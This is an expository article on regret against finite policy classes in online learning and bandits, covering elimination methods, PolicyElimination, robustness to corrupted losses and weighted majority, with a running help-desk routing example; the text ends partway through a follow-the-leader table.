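# Competing with the Best Fixed Policy in Hindsight: Regret against Finite Policy Classes

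## What it means to compete with the best policy in hindsight

In regret minimisation, a learner makes repeated decisions and tries to do nearly as well as the best single policy on a fixed list. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly based on what the learner observes first, and the best policy is the one with the lowest total loss on the losses that actually occurred. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best policy. Some regret is unavoidable because nobody can identify the best policy before the losses arrive. But simple algorithms can make the average regret per decision shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows, even when the losses follow no pattern.

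Shalizi's notebook page *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) lists "prediction with expert advice", "individual-sequence prediction" and "on-line learning" as names for the field. A large branch of it studies "multi-armed bandits", named after a row of slot machines. An "expert" in this field is a policy on the list, such as a weather forecaster, a computer program or the instruction "always choose option 3".

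The idea goes back to James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, who published it in a 1957 paper on playing the same game many times. Hannan had been an army meteorologist in the Second World War, and he recalled in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) that forecasters sometimes searched old records for days resembling the current one and predicted whatever had followed. His 1957 strategy similarly relies on the past. At each stage it chooses a slightly smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past play, and Hannan compares its performance with that of the best single reply to the opponent's whole record. The paper was hard to read, few people knew its results, and computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s.

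In 1965, Thomas Cover exactly solved the small case of guessing the next bit of an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s in competition with two policies, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. Researchers are still proving theorems about the general problem. In *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, Calder and Drenska (2026) proved that with six or more experts, an adversary has no single best strategy based only on the experts' current ranking.

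### The game, round by round

The learner starts with a list of N policies, called the policy class. It has K actions to choose from and T rounds to play, and T is called the horizon. Each round t goes like this:

1. The learner observes a context $x_t$, and works out which action $\pi(x_t)$ each policy $\pi$ recommends.
2. The environment settles a loss $\ell_t(a)$ for every action $a$, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It does so without seeing which action the learner is about to take.
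3. The learner takes an action $a_t$, usually by drawing it at random from a probability distribution $p_t$ over the K actions.
4. The learner suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$ and receives some feedback.

Suppose a company help desk receives 10,000 requests and must send each one to one of ten teams. The context is the text of the request. The loss is 0 if the team resolves the request and 1 if it doesn't. The manager has collected 1,000 routing rules. Some are constant ("everything to team 4") and others depend on keywords, the customer or the time of day. So there are N = 1,000 policies, K = 10 actions and T = 10,000 rounds.

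Under full feedback, the learner sees the losses of all ten actions at the end of each round. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives investment as the standard case, because tomorrow's prices show how every stock did, including the ones the investor did not buy. The learner can therefore score all 1,000 policies by looking up the loss of the action each one recommended.

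Under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Medicine is the usual example, since a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not find out how the others would have worked. The help desk is in the same position: nobody learns what team 7 would have made of a request that went to team 2. The learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks inferior because it needs the information. (There are settings in between. A shop that quotes a price and gets a yes or a no learns only whether the customer's limit was above or below it.)

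When policies outnumber actions, a single loss observed under bandit feedback can give information about several policies. The 1,000 rules can recommend at most ten different teams for a given request, so one observed loss applies to every rule that recommended the chosen team. If the learner picks the team uniformly at random, it learns the loss of 100 rules on average.

### Regret against a list of policies

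Write $\Pi$ for the policy class. The regret after T rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi(x_t)).$$

If the best of the 1,000 rules would have left 2,000 of 10,000 requests unresolved and the learner left 2,300, the learner's regret is 300, or 0.03 per request. A learner that picks a rule at random for each request, when the average rule fails half the time, would leave about 5,000 unresolved. Its regret would be about 3,000, and would double if the horizon doubled. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the horizon T. If it grew like the square root of T, a regret of 300 over 10,000 requests would become 600 over 40,000, which halves the regret per request.

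Regret can also be negative, because a learner that switches policies at the right moments can beat every fixed policy in the class.

A fixed policy, unlike a fixed action, can give different actions in different rounds. For example, a rule that sends password problems to team 3 and billing questions to team 7 is a single policy.

The learner is compared with the best fixed policy, rather than the best sequence of actions chosen freely in each round, because no learner can always come close to that sequence. Suppose there are two actions, and a fair coin flip in each round decides which has loss 1 and which has loss 0. The best sequence has zero total loss, but every learner has an expected loss of T/2 over T rounds, because past flips give no information about the next one. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected gap is 5,000 for every algorithm, so the comparison can't distinguish good algorithms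 from bad ones.

The learner's regret is much smaller against the better of the two fixed actions. By chance, one of them does slightly better than the other, and its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 4,960, so the learner's regret averages about 40. This agrees with Cover's result, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998) restate in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, that with two constant policies, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee on every sequence approaches 0.4 times the square root of T. The number of competitors makes the same difference in the help desk example. There are 10 to the power 10,000 possible sequences of routing decisions, and some of them do extremely well for any pattern of losses, but there are only 1,000 rules, and few of them can do well by chance over 10,000 requests.

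### Where the losses come from

The learner's easiest case is when losses are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the environment draws each round's context and losses from one unchanging distribution, independently of earlier rounds. Outcomes for successive patients with the same disease are a reasonable example. The learner can then use past averages to predict future ones, and its problem is purely statistical.

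An oblivious adversary may choose any losses, but it fixes all of them before play begins. It fills in a table with a row for each action and a column for each round, and keeps it hidden from the learner. The losses need not be chosen to hurt the learner. Seldin gives the example of a small investor in the stock market. The market does not play against this investor, but its patterns disappear as other traders exploit them. The adversary can also draw the table from a distribution, so i.i.d. losses are a special case.

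An adaptive adversary may set each round's losses after looking at the learner's past actions. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a rigged casino whose owner watches how a gambler plays and adjusts the machines. The adversary need not be malicious. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives ordinary examples, such as readers whose tastes shift with the articles a site shows them, or bidders who learn how an auction's reserve price moves. At the help desk, customers might start wording their requests to reach the team they like.

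These adversaries are why the learner draws its action at random. Suppose the learner is deterministic and the adversary knows its program. The adversary can simulate all 10,000 decisions in advance, assign a loss of 1 to each action the learner will take, and assign 0 to the other nine. The learner then loses 10,000. It took at least one of the ten actions at most 1,000 times, so always taking that action would have lost at most 1,000. With the ten constant policies on the list, the regret is at least 9,000. Randomness protects the learner because the adversary can't predict the draw, even if it knows the probabilities.

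### Regret on average and regret on a single run

When the game involves randomness, regret is a random variable, and a theorem has to specify which feature of it is bounded. Papers use the word "regret" for several different quantities, so it helps to check which one a result bounds.

Expected regret is the average of $R_T$ over all the randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}(R_T) = \mathbb{E}\Big( \sum_{t} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{t} \ell_t(\pi(x_t)) \Big).$$

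Pseudo-regret takes the averages first and the minimum afterwards:

$$\bar{R}_T = \mathbb{E}\Big( \sum_{t} \ell_t(a_t) \Big) - \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\Big( \sum_{t} \ell_t(\pi(x_t)) \Big).$$

Expected regret compares the learner with the policy that turned out best on each run, while pseudo-regret compares it with the policy that has the lowest expected loss, which someone who knew all the probabilities would choose in advance. Choosing the policy in hindsight can only lower the competitor's loss, so pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret.

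Seldin illustrates the gap with coin flips. Suppose the loss of each action in each round is an independent fair coin flip, and the list consists of the ten constant policies. Over 10,000 rounds, each policy has an expected loss of 5,000, and so does any learner, so the pseudo-regret is exactly 0. But each policy's total loss has a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of the ten totals is on average about 77 below the mean. Expected regret is therefore about 77, although no learner could have done better. Seldin considers pseudo-regret the more reasonable measure for i.i.d. losses, because expected regret compares the learner's single run with the luckiest of several policies. That seems right if one cares about choosing well rather than about the final total.

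When the adversary adapts, the gap between pseudo-regret and actual regret can be very large. Suppose a learner flips a fair coin between two teams in each of 10,000 rounds. After the first round, the adversary makes the team the learner picked perfect and the other useless for the rest of the game. The learner loses about 5,000. Before play starts, each team has an even chance of ending with a loss of 0 or 9,999, so each team's expected loss is also about 5,000 and the pseudo-regret is 0. But on every run one of the two teams has a loss of 0, so the actual regret is about 5,000.

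Against an oblivious adversary, a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every loss table also bounds expected regret, because the best policy for a given table does not depend on the learner's draws. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that this implication can fail when the adversary adapts. When two learning algorithms play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each is an adaptive adversary for the other. *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) shows that pseudo-regret bounds for both players do not imply that their play converges to a solution of the game.

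A learner can have low expected regret and still have very high regret on rare runs. For example, a learner with a regret of 0 on 99 runs out of 100 and 10,000 on the remaining one has an expected regret of 100. A high-probability bound limits how often such runs can occur. For a chosen small number δ, it guarantees that the regret stays below a stated limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where the limit rises slowly as δ shrinks. Such bounds exist even for bandit feedback and an adaptive adversary, for instance for the Exp3.P algorithm.

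### Estimating losses the learner did not see

Under bandit feedback the learner needs some way to score actions that it did not take. The standard device is the importance-weighted estimate. If the learner took action $a$, which had probability $p_t(a)$, it divides the observed loss by that probability. It scores every other action as 0:

$$\hat{\ell}_t(a) = \frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)} \ \text{ if } a_t = a, \qquad \hat{\ell}_t(a) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

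The estimate gives an action the learner did not take a loss of 0, the best possible score, and it can give the action the learner did take a loss far above 1, which no real loss can reach. These two distortions cancel on average. Suppose team 7's true loss on some request is 0.6 (allowing partial losses for slow repairs), and the learner sends the request there with probability 0.2. The estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, so its average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, the true loss. In general, the probability in the denominator cancels the probability of observing the loss, so the average is $\ell_t(a)$ whenever $p_t(a) > 0$. The argument also needs the loss to be settled before the learner's draw, which the rules of the game ensure.

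A single estimate can be inaccurate even if the estimates are right on average. In the table, the true loss stays at 0.6 while the probability of choosing the action varies.

| Probability of choosing the action | Estimate if chosen | Estimate if not chosen | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0 | 0.6 | about 6.0 |

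If the true loss stayed at 0.6 in every round, a learner who chose the action with probability 0.5 would need to average these estimates over 144 rounds to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.05. With probability 0.01, it would need more than 14,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole help-desk game. Seldin gives the general bound that the average of the squared estimate is at most $1/p_t(a)$. So when an algorithm chooses an action less often to avoid wasting rounds on it, its estimates of that action's loss also become less accurate, and much of the design of bandit algorithms goes into managing this tradeoff.

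In each round, every policy receives the estimate for the action it recommended. If the help desk picks team 2 with probability 0.1 and the request comes back unresolved, all the rules that recommended team 2 get a score of 10 for that round, and the other rules get 0. The noise in a rule's score depends on how likely the learner was to choose the recommended team, not on how likely it was to follow that particular rule. This is why the problem is manageable with 1,000 rules and ten actions.

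### What low regret does not promise

Regret compares a learner only with the best policy on the list, so a learner can have low regret and still perform badly. If the best of the 1,000 rules leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 requests unresolved, then a learner with a regret of 300 leaves 9,300 unresolved, even though its guarantee holds. Regret can also be low because the policies on the list barely differ. In an extreme example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, two policies for guessing bits agree in every round except the first, so the smallest regret a learner can guarantee is half a mistake, however long the game lasts. Adding better and more varied policies improves the benchmark, but it also gives the learner more policies to tell apart.

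The sum in the formula weights every round equally, so a missed emergency counts as much as an unanswered question about parking unless whoever sets the losses assigns a larger loss to the emergency.

The regret formula evaluates each policy on the losses that occurred while the learner was playing. If the environment reacts to the learner's actions, a policy followed from the start might have met quite different losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how badly this can mislead. Suppose that a certain action always causes the adversary to assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever loses nearly the maximum, but its regret never rises above a constant, because its own choices made the recorded losses nearly as high for every competitor. The paper proposes using policy regret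 instead, which evaluates each policy on the losses it would have met had the learner followed it throughout.

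## Eliminating policies that have proved worse

A learner that wants to match the best policy on a list can start by crossing off the ones that do badly. This works well if those policies would continue to do badly, and the proof for the simplest case takes a few lines.

### One policy that never errs

Suppose the help desk only has to decide whether each request is urgent. It finds out the right answer afterwards, and one of its 1,000 rules is always right, but nobody knows which. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the rules that have not yet been wrong and answers each request as the majority of them would. It then drops every rule that answered wrongly.

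Each time the learner errs, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong too, so the list shrinks to half its length or less. After $m$ mistakes it holds at most $N/2^m$ rules. The learner never removes the perfect rule, so $N/2^m \ge 1$ and therefore $m \le \log_2 N$. Starting from 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, however many requests it handles.

The proof assumes nothing about how the requests arrive. An adversary may pick them to cause as many mistakes as possible, and as long as one rule stays perfect, the bound holds even for a learner that doesn't randomise. The learner still needs the vote to keep its mistakes few. Jamieson (2026) points out in *Interactive Machine Learning* that if a learner just follows some rule with a clean record, an adversary can pick a request on which the clean rules disagree and make the learner's answer the wrong one. If each such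 request shows only one rule to be wrong, the learner errs 999 times.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 9 mistakes here. With nine requests and 512 rules, one for each possible sequence of nine yes-or-no answers, an adversary can make all nine of the learner's answers wrong while one rule gets every answer right. Randomising can't reduce the number of mistakes by more than half, because if coin flips decide the right answers, every learner makes 4.5 mistakes on average.

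The idea also works with ten teams, even under bandit feedback. The learner sends each request to the team that the most surviving rules recommend. At least a tenth of the survivors recommend that team, and if the request comes back unresolved, the learner drops all of them. Each mistake therefore leaves at most nine tenths of the list. The learner makes at most 65 mistakes, because by then only the perfect rule could remain.

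If no rule is perfect, the method soon eliminates all of them. For example, if each of the 1,000 rules left 20% of requests unresolved, independently from one request to the next, on average only about one would have resolved all of the first 31. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* then turns to weighted majority, which lowers a policy's voting weight after each mistake instead of eliminating it. The alternative is to keep eliminating policies, but only on stronger evidence.

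### Allowing for bad luck

Past losses are evidence about future ones only if they are similar, so we assume that losses are i.i.d. and, for now, that feedback is full. Let $L(\pi)$ be the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in one round and $\hat L_t(\pi)$ its average loss over the first $t$ rounds. The learner sees only the average, so it needs to know how far the average can differ from the expected loss by chance.

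Hoeffding's inequality answers this for a single policy. For t independent losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat L_t(\pi) - L(\pi)| > w\big) \le 2e^{-2tw^2}.$$

(The proof considers the exponential of λ times the sum of the deviations. Each round contributes a factor of at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ to its average, independence lets the factors multiply, and λ = 4w gives the tightest result.)

The learner watches N policies over T rounds, and any of these NT averages could mislead it. The union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, here $2NTe^{-2tw^2}$ if the learner uses the same probability of failure for each average. Setting this equal to a chosen δ and solving for w gives the confidence width

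$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2NT/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's average then stays within $w_t$ of its expected loss in every round. Because N and T appear only inside the logarithm, $w_t$ grows slowly as either increases. With δ = 0.05, the width after 10,000 rounds would be 0.014 if the bound had to hold for a single policy in that round alone. For all 1,000 rules in all 10,000 rounds, it is 0.031.

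The learner drops any policy whose average exceeds the lowest average by more than $2w_t$. Suppose that every average is within $w_t$ of its policy's expected loss, and let π* be the policy with the lowest expected loss. Its average is at most $L(\pi^*) + w_t$, and no policy has an average below $L(\pi^*) - w_t$, so the learner never drops π*. Any remaining policy has an average at most $2w_t$ above the lowest, hence at most $L(\pi^*) + 3w_t$, so its expected loss is at most $L(\pi^*) + 4w_t$.

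For example, if the best rule fails on 20% of requests and another fails on 50%, the learner typically drops the worse one after about 440 requests. As long as the averages stay within their widths, it does so by request 1,761.

Adding up $4w_t$ over 10,000 rounds gives a regret, measured in expected losses, of at most about 2,520. A learner with full feedback can lower this bound to about 1,260 without dropping any policy, by following whichever one has the lowest average loss so far, which is at most $2w_t$ worse than the best. Dropping a policy therefore only saves the work of scoring it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* calls i.i.d. losses with full feedback "easy" because the learner sees every loss anyway and has nothing to explore.

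### PolicyElimination: the same idea under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback every piece of evidence costs a round, so it pays to stop collecting evidence about policies that are clearly bad.

The learner cannot try the rules one at a time, because 10,000 requests shared among 1,000 rules would give each rule only ten trials. A better plan is to send the first few thousand requests to teams at random, score all the rules with importance-weighted estimates, and then follow the best one. Jamieson shows that the regret of this plan grows like $T^{2/3}$. At the help desk, the learner should send about 2,200 requests at random, which gives a regret bound of roughly 9,050 over 10,000 requests. The plan wastes random requests on rules that the learner could already have rejected, and the learner stops gathering evidence about close rivals as soon as it commits to one rule.

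The PolicyElimination algorithm in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Dudik, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) removes both kinds of waste. It explores in every round but, apart from a little smoothing, only among the policies that could still be the best. The paper states the algorithm for rewards, and the version below uses losses, which doesn't change the argument.

The algorithm needs three quantities that change with the round t:

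$$\delta_t = \frac{\delta}{4Nt^2}, \qquad b_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln(1/\delta_t)}{t}}, \qquad \mu_t = \min\left\{\frac{1}{2K},\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2Kt}}\right\}.$$

Here $b_t$ is a confidence width, which does the job that $w_t$ did before, and $\mu_t$ is the smallest probability that the learner gives to any action. Write $P(a \mid x)$ for the probability of ending up with action a in context x if the learner draws a policy from the distribution P and does what it recommends. Let $\Pi_0$ be the whole class. In round t the learner does the following:

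1. It chooses a distribution $P_t$ over the surviving policies $\Pi_{t-1}$ such that every survivor π satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{(1-K\mu_t)P_t(\pi(x)\mid x) + \mu_t}\right] \le 2K.$$
2. It observes the context $x_t$ and smooths the action probabilities, giving action a the probability $q_t(a) = (1-K\mu_t)P_t(a \mid x_t) + \mu_t$.
3. It draws an action from $q_t$ and sees that action's loss.
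4. It updates every survivor's average importance-weighted loss, using $q_t$ in the denominator.
5. It drops every policy whose average exceeds the lowest average among the survivors by more than $2b_t$.

Since the average squared estimate is at most 1/q, the left-hand side of the condition in step 1 bounds the variance of π's estimate in one round. The condition therefore keeps this variance below 2K, or 20 at the help desk, for all surviving policies at once. Picking teams uniformly at random would lower the bound to 10, but it would send most requests to teams that no good rule recommends.

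Drawing a survivor uniformly at random would not keep the variance limit low for every rule. Suppose that 999 surviving rules send every request to team 2 and one sends every request to team 7. The learner would then try team 7 about once in 1,000 requests, and the lone rule's variance limit before smoothing would be 1,000. Giving that rule half of the probability lowers the limit to 2 for all the rules. The distribution $P_t$ spreads probability over the actions on which the survivors disagree, regardless of how well they have performed. Only step 5 takes performance into account.

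### Why such a distribution always exists

The example with two teams was easy because the policies ignored the context. In general, policies agree on some requests and disagree on others, and a single distribution over policies has to work for all requests. Dudik and colleagues prove that such a distribution exists by imagining a game.

A player called Prover picks a mixture W of surviving policies. An opponent called Falsifier then picks a mixture Z of survivors, trying to make the following quantity large:

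$$f(W,Z) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \frac{Z(a\mid x)}{(1-K\mu)W(a\mid x)+\mu}.$$

If Falsifier puts all its weight on a single policy, f equals the left-hand side of the condition in step 1. So Prover has a suitable distribution if it can keep f at or below 2K whatever Falsifier does.

Because f is linear in Z and convex in W, Sion's minimax theorem shows that the order of play does not change the value of the game, so we can let Falsifier move first instead of Prover. Prover can then copy Falsifier's mixture, setting W = Z. Each action contributes at most $1/(1-K\mu)$ to the sum, because the $Z(a \mid x)$ in the numerator cancels the one in the denominator. With K actions the total is at most $K/(1-K\mu)$, which is at most 2K since μ is at most 1/(2K).

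Copying works because an action that Falsifier rarely takes has a large 1/q but also little weight in the average. The proof does not show how to find the distribution, though, because in the real problem Prover moves first and has nothing to copy.

Jamieson's proof suggests a way to find P. Suppose there is no smoothing and P maximises the average over contexts of $\sum_a \ln P(a \mid x)$, where the sum runs over the actions that some survivor recommends. At the maximum, shifting a little probability towards any survivor π cannot increase this average. Its rate of change in that direction is $\mathbb{E}_x[1/P(\pi(x)\mid x)]$ minus the average number of recommended actions, and that number is at most K. So $\mathbb{E}_x[1/P(\pi(x)\mid x)]$ is at most K for every survivor, and P can be found by maximising a concave function.

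Researchers are still improving this step. In *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best, without trying to limit the reward lost during the search. They compute an exploration distribution by repeatedly raising the weight of the policies whose estimates would be noisiest, until no policy's estimate is very noisy. Existing regret-minimising algorithms need about $(K/\varepsilon^2)\ln(N/\delta)$ rounds to find such a policy. If only one action is right in each context, the new method reduces the factor $K/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^2 + K/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten teams and ε = 0.05, this factor falls from 4,000 to 600.

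### The bound and what it is worth

With the variance under control, the rest of the analysis resembles the full-feedback case. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because the learner's probabilities in one round depend on what happened earlier. Dudik and colleagues use a version of Freedman's inequality, which allows such dependence and takes the variance into account. They show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor's average stays within $b_t$ of its expected value in every round. The two steps used with $w_t$ then show that the best policy always survives and that every survivor is at most $4b_t$ worse. Adding up $4b_t$ over the rounds gives

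$$\text{regret} \le 16\sqrt{2TK\ln\frac{4T^2N}{\delta}}.$$

This sum leaves out the regret from smoothing, which makes the learner pick a team at random with probability $K\mu_t$. This probability is never more than $b_t/4$, so including the extra regret would raise the 16 to about 17.

The bound grows like the square root of T, up to a logarithmic factor, and the number of policies hardly affects it. Replacing the help desk's 1,000 rules with a million would raise it by about 11%. But with K = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound at T = 10,000 is about 39,000, while regret over 10,000 rounds can never exceed 10,000. The bound is uninformative until about 182,000 requests, when it first falls below T. To guarantee a regret of 0.1 per request, the help desk would need about 23 million requests. The bound for the cruder plan of exploring at random and then committing is smaller until roughly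 80 million requests.

An algorithm with a loose bound often does much better in practice than the bound suggests, but this one may not, because the large constants are in $b_t$, which determines when the algorithm drops a policy.

| Requests so far | Width with full feedback, $w_t$ | Width in PolicyElimination, $b_t$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.31 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

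After 10,000 requests, a rule still remains unless its average is about 0.98 above the lowest, so the help desk would drop almost no rules during the whole game. The rule that fails on 50% of requests would remain for about 123,000 requests, while a learner with full feedback typically drops it after about 440. A practitioner could use narrower widths, but the proof would no longer apply.

Assuming i.i.d. losses does help when feedback arrives late. Suppose the help desk learns the outcome of a request only after 100 more have come in. Dudik and colleagues prove that a delay of τ rounds replaces $\sqrt{T}$ in the bound with $\tau + \sqrt{T}$. With τ = 100, this doubles the term at T = 10,000 but increases it by only a tenth at T = 1,000,000. Against an adversary, the same delay can multiply regret by $\sqrt{\tau} = 10$, however large T is.

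Dudik and colleagues note that their algorithm has to keep track of every surviving policy, which is impractical when there are many. Oracle-based methods avoid this. They also note that the algorithm needs to know the exact distribution of contexts, because step 1 averages over it. Bibaut, Chambaz and van der Laan (2020), in *Generalized Policy Elimination*, replace that average with one over the contexts seen so far, and extend the method to some infinite policy classes.

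The remaining drawback is that the learner can never recover if it drops the best policy by mistake. Even when losses are i.i.d., this can happen with probability up to δ, and the regret may then grow in proportion to T. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 requests, such mistakes could add up to 500 to the expected regret. Choosing δ = 1/T reduces this to at most 1 but makes the confidence widths slightly larger.

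### A policy that starts badly

If the losses change over time, the best policy can be eliminated even without bad luck. Suppose rule A depends on a newly formed team. A leaves 60% of the first 1,000 requests unresolved while the team is in training, and 10% after that. Rule B leaves 30% unresolved throughout, and no rule other than A beats B. Over 10,000 requests, A would leave 1,500 unresolved and B would leave 3,000, so A is the best fixed policy in hindsight.

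Even with full feedback, the elimination rule drops A after about 440 requests. A really was much worse than B during that time, but the learner never reconsiders A. From then on it can do no better than follow B, and its regret is about 1,500. Over 100,000 requests its regret would be about 19,500, so the regret per request does not shrink.

A learner that kept A on its list and always followed the rule with the lowest average would return to A after 2,500 requests, when the two averages cross. It would leave about 1,500 requests unresolved in total, the same as A. (This learner is deterministic, though, so an adversary could exploit it.)

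Under bandit feedback the damage is harder to notice, because once the learner stops sending requests to the new team, it gets no data that would show the team has improved. PolicyElimination would make the same mistake as the simpler method, but its confidence widths are so large that the team would first have to perform badly for more than 100,000 requests.

A malicious outsider can cause the same failure by corrupting only a few rounds. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that it seems unpopular. They show that corrupting only the first rounds, on the order of log T of them, can make a standard elimination algorithm permanently discard the best action. At the help desk, suppose that A actually fails on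 10% of requests and B on 30%, but a saboteur makes the records show A failing every time. With full feedback, the learner drops A after about 81 requests. False records for less than 1% of the game then lead to almost 2,000 more unresolved requests than if the learner had used A throughout.

If the learner knows that the total amount of corruption is at most C, it can protect the best policy from elimination by adding C/t to the confidence width $w_t$, because corruption of C can shift an average over t rounds by at most C/t. The learner then takes longer to drop bad policies. Lykouris and colleagues also handle the case where C is unknown. They run several copies of the elimination algorithm side by side, with the faster copies more vulnerable to corruption and the slower ones more robust. The learner uses the slow copies only occasionally, so they are exposed to only a small share of the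 corruption, and whenever a slow copy eliminates an action, the faster copies must drop it too. The resulting regret grows in proportion to C.

In contrast, the algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) never drops an action completely. The learner divides the game into stages of increasing length and spends most of each stage on the action that did best in the previous one, but tries every other action a fixed number of times. If the corruption affects only an early part of the game, later stages provide uncorrupted evidence and the learner can return to the best action.

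With full feedback, keeping every policy gives even lower regret. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) study a form of exponential weights, which lowers the probability of choosing policies that perform badly but never excludes them. They prove that if the learner knows the gap Δ between the expected losses of the best and second-best policies, its expected pseudo-regret is at most $4\ln(N)/\Delta + 4C$, and that a version that needs neither Δ nor C does as well up to a constant factor. Regret proportional to C is unavoidable, because an adversary can hide all differences between two policies for the first C rounds, so the learner can't tell which is better. In the sabotage example, where Δ is 0.2 and C is at most 81, the bound is about 460, compared with the loss of almost 2,000 from elimination.

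## Exponential weights when every policy's loss is seen

Elimination either keeps a policy or drops it for good. Exponential weights gives every policy a weight and lowers it a little after each loss, so a policy with a bad record has little influence but can regain it. In Section 2's example of a newly formed team, elimination left about 3,000 requests unresolved, while the bound proved below shows that exponential weights leaves at most 1,686 unresolved on average.

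The method in this section needs full feedback. The help desk gets this when it classifies requests as urgent or not, because once it knows the right answer, it can mark all 1,000 rules right or wrong.

### Voting with weights

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, modify the halving algorithm so that it works even when no rule is perfect. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each request, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that answer "urgent" and of those that answer "not urgent", and gives the answer with the larger total. It then multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by a fixed β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. Setting β = 0 gives the halving algorithm. With β = 1/2, a rule that has made three mistakes has an eighth of the weight of a rule that has made none.

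Let m be the number of mistakes the best rule makes and M the number the learner makes. For β = 1/2, Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves that

$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. When the learner errs, the rules that chose the wrong answer hold at least half of the total weight, and their weights are halved. So each mistake cuts the total to at most three quarters of its previous value, and after M mistakes it is at most $N(3/4)^M$. The total is also at least the weight of the best rule, which is $(1/2)^m$. Therefore $(1/2)^m \le N(3/4)^M$, and taking logarithms gives $M \le (m + \log_2 N)/\log_2(4/3)$.

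If the best rule errs on 2,000 of the 10,000 requests, the learner makes at most about 4,840 mistakes. This bound is weak, since flipping coins would lead to 5,000 mistakes on average. If the best rule errs on more than about 21% of requests, coin flips have the better guarantee.

A gentler penalty helps. Littlestone and Warmuth's bound for general β is

$$M \le \frac{m\ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{\ln\big(2/(1+\beta)\big)}.$$

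With β = 0.9 the limit falls to about 4,240. As β approaches 1, the factor in front of m falls towards 2 but never below it.

### Why the learner has to draw at random

No deterministic learner can do better than that factor of 2. As in Section 1, an adversary that knows the learner's program can make it err in all T rounds. If the list contains only the rules "always urgent" and "always not urgent", exactly one errs in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes.

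The factor of two remains even when the best rule errs less often. The adversary can play this way for 2,000 requests, making the learner wrong every time while the better constant rule errs at most 1,000 times, and then make that rule right on the remaining 8,000. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) note in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that randomising removes the factor.

Weighted majority is most wasteful when the vote is close, because the learner is certain to err even if only 51% of the weight is behind the wrong answer. Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version answers "urgent" with probability equal to the share of the weight behind that answer, so it would err with probability 0.51 in this case. The learner can do the same by drawing one rule with probability proportional to its weight and following it.

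The learner's probability of error is now exactly the share of the weight that was wrong, so the total weight measures the expected number of mistakes much more closely. Charikar's proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}(M) \le \frac{m\ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.9 and m = 2,000, the limit is about 2,176 mistakes, compared with 4,240 for the deterministic vote. The learner can now bring the factor in front of m as close to 1 as it likes by raising β, but this also raises the multiple of ln N. It therefore makes sense to return to regret instead of ratios. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, also measure performance by expected regret, and make no assumption about where the right answers come from.

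### Why following the leader fails

A simpler method is to follow whichever policy has the lowest total loss so far, which works well when losses are i.i.d. (Section 2). De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a sequence of losses on which it fails. Policy A loses 1/2 in the first round, and after that policies B and A take turns losing 1, starting with B.

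| Round | Total of A so far | Total of B so far | Leader | Loss of A | Loss of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
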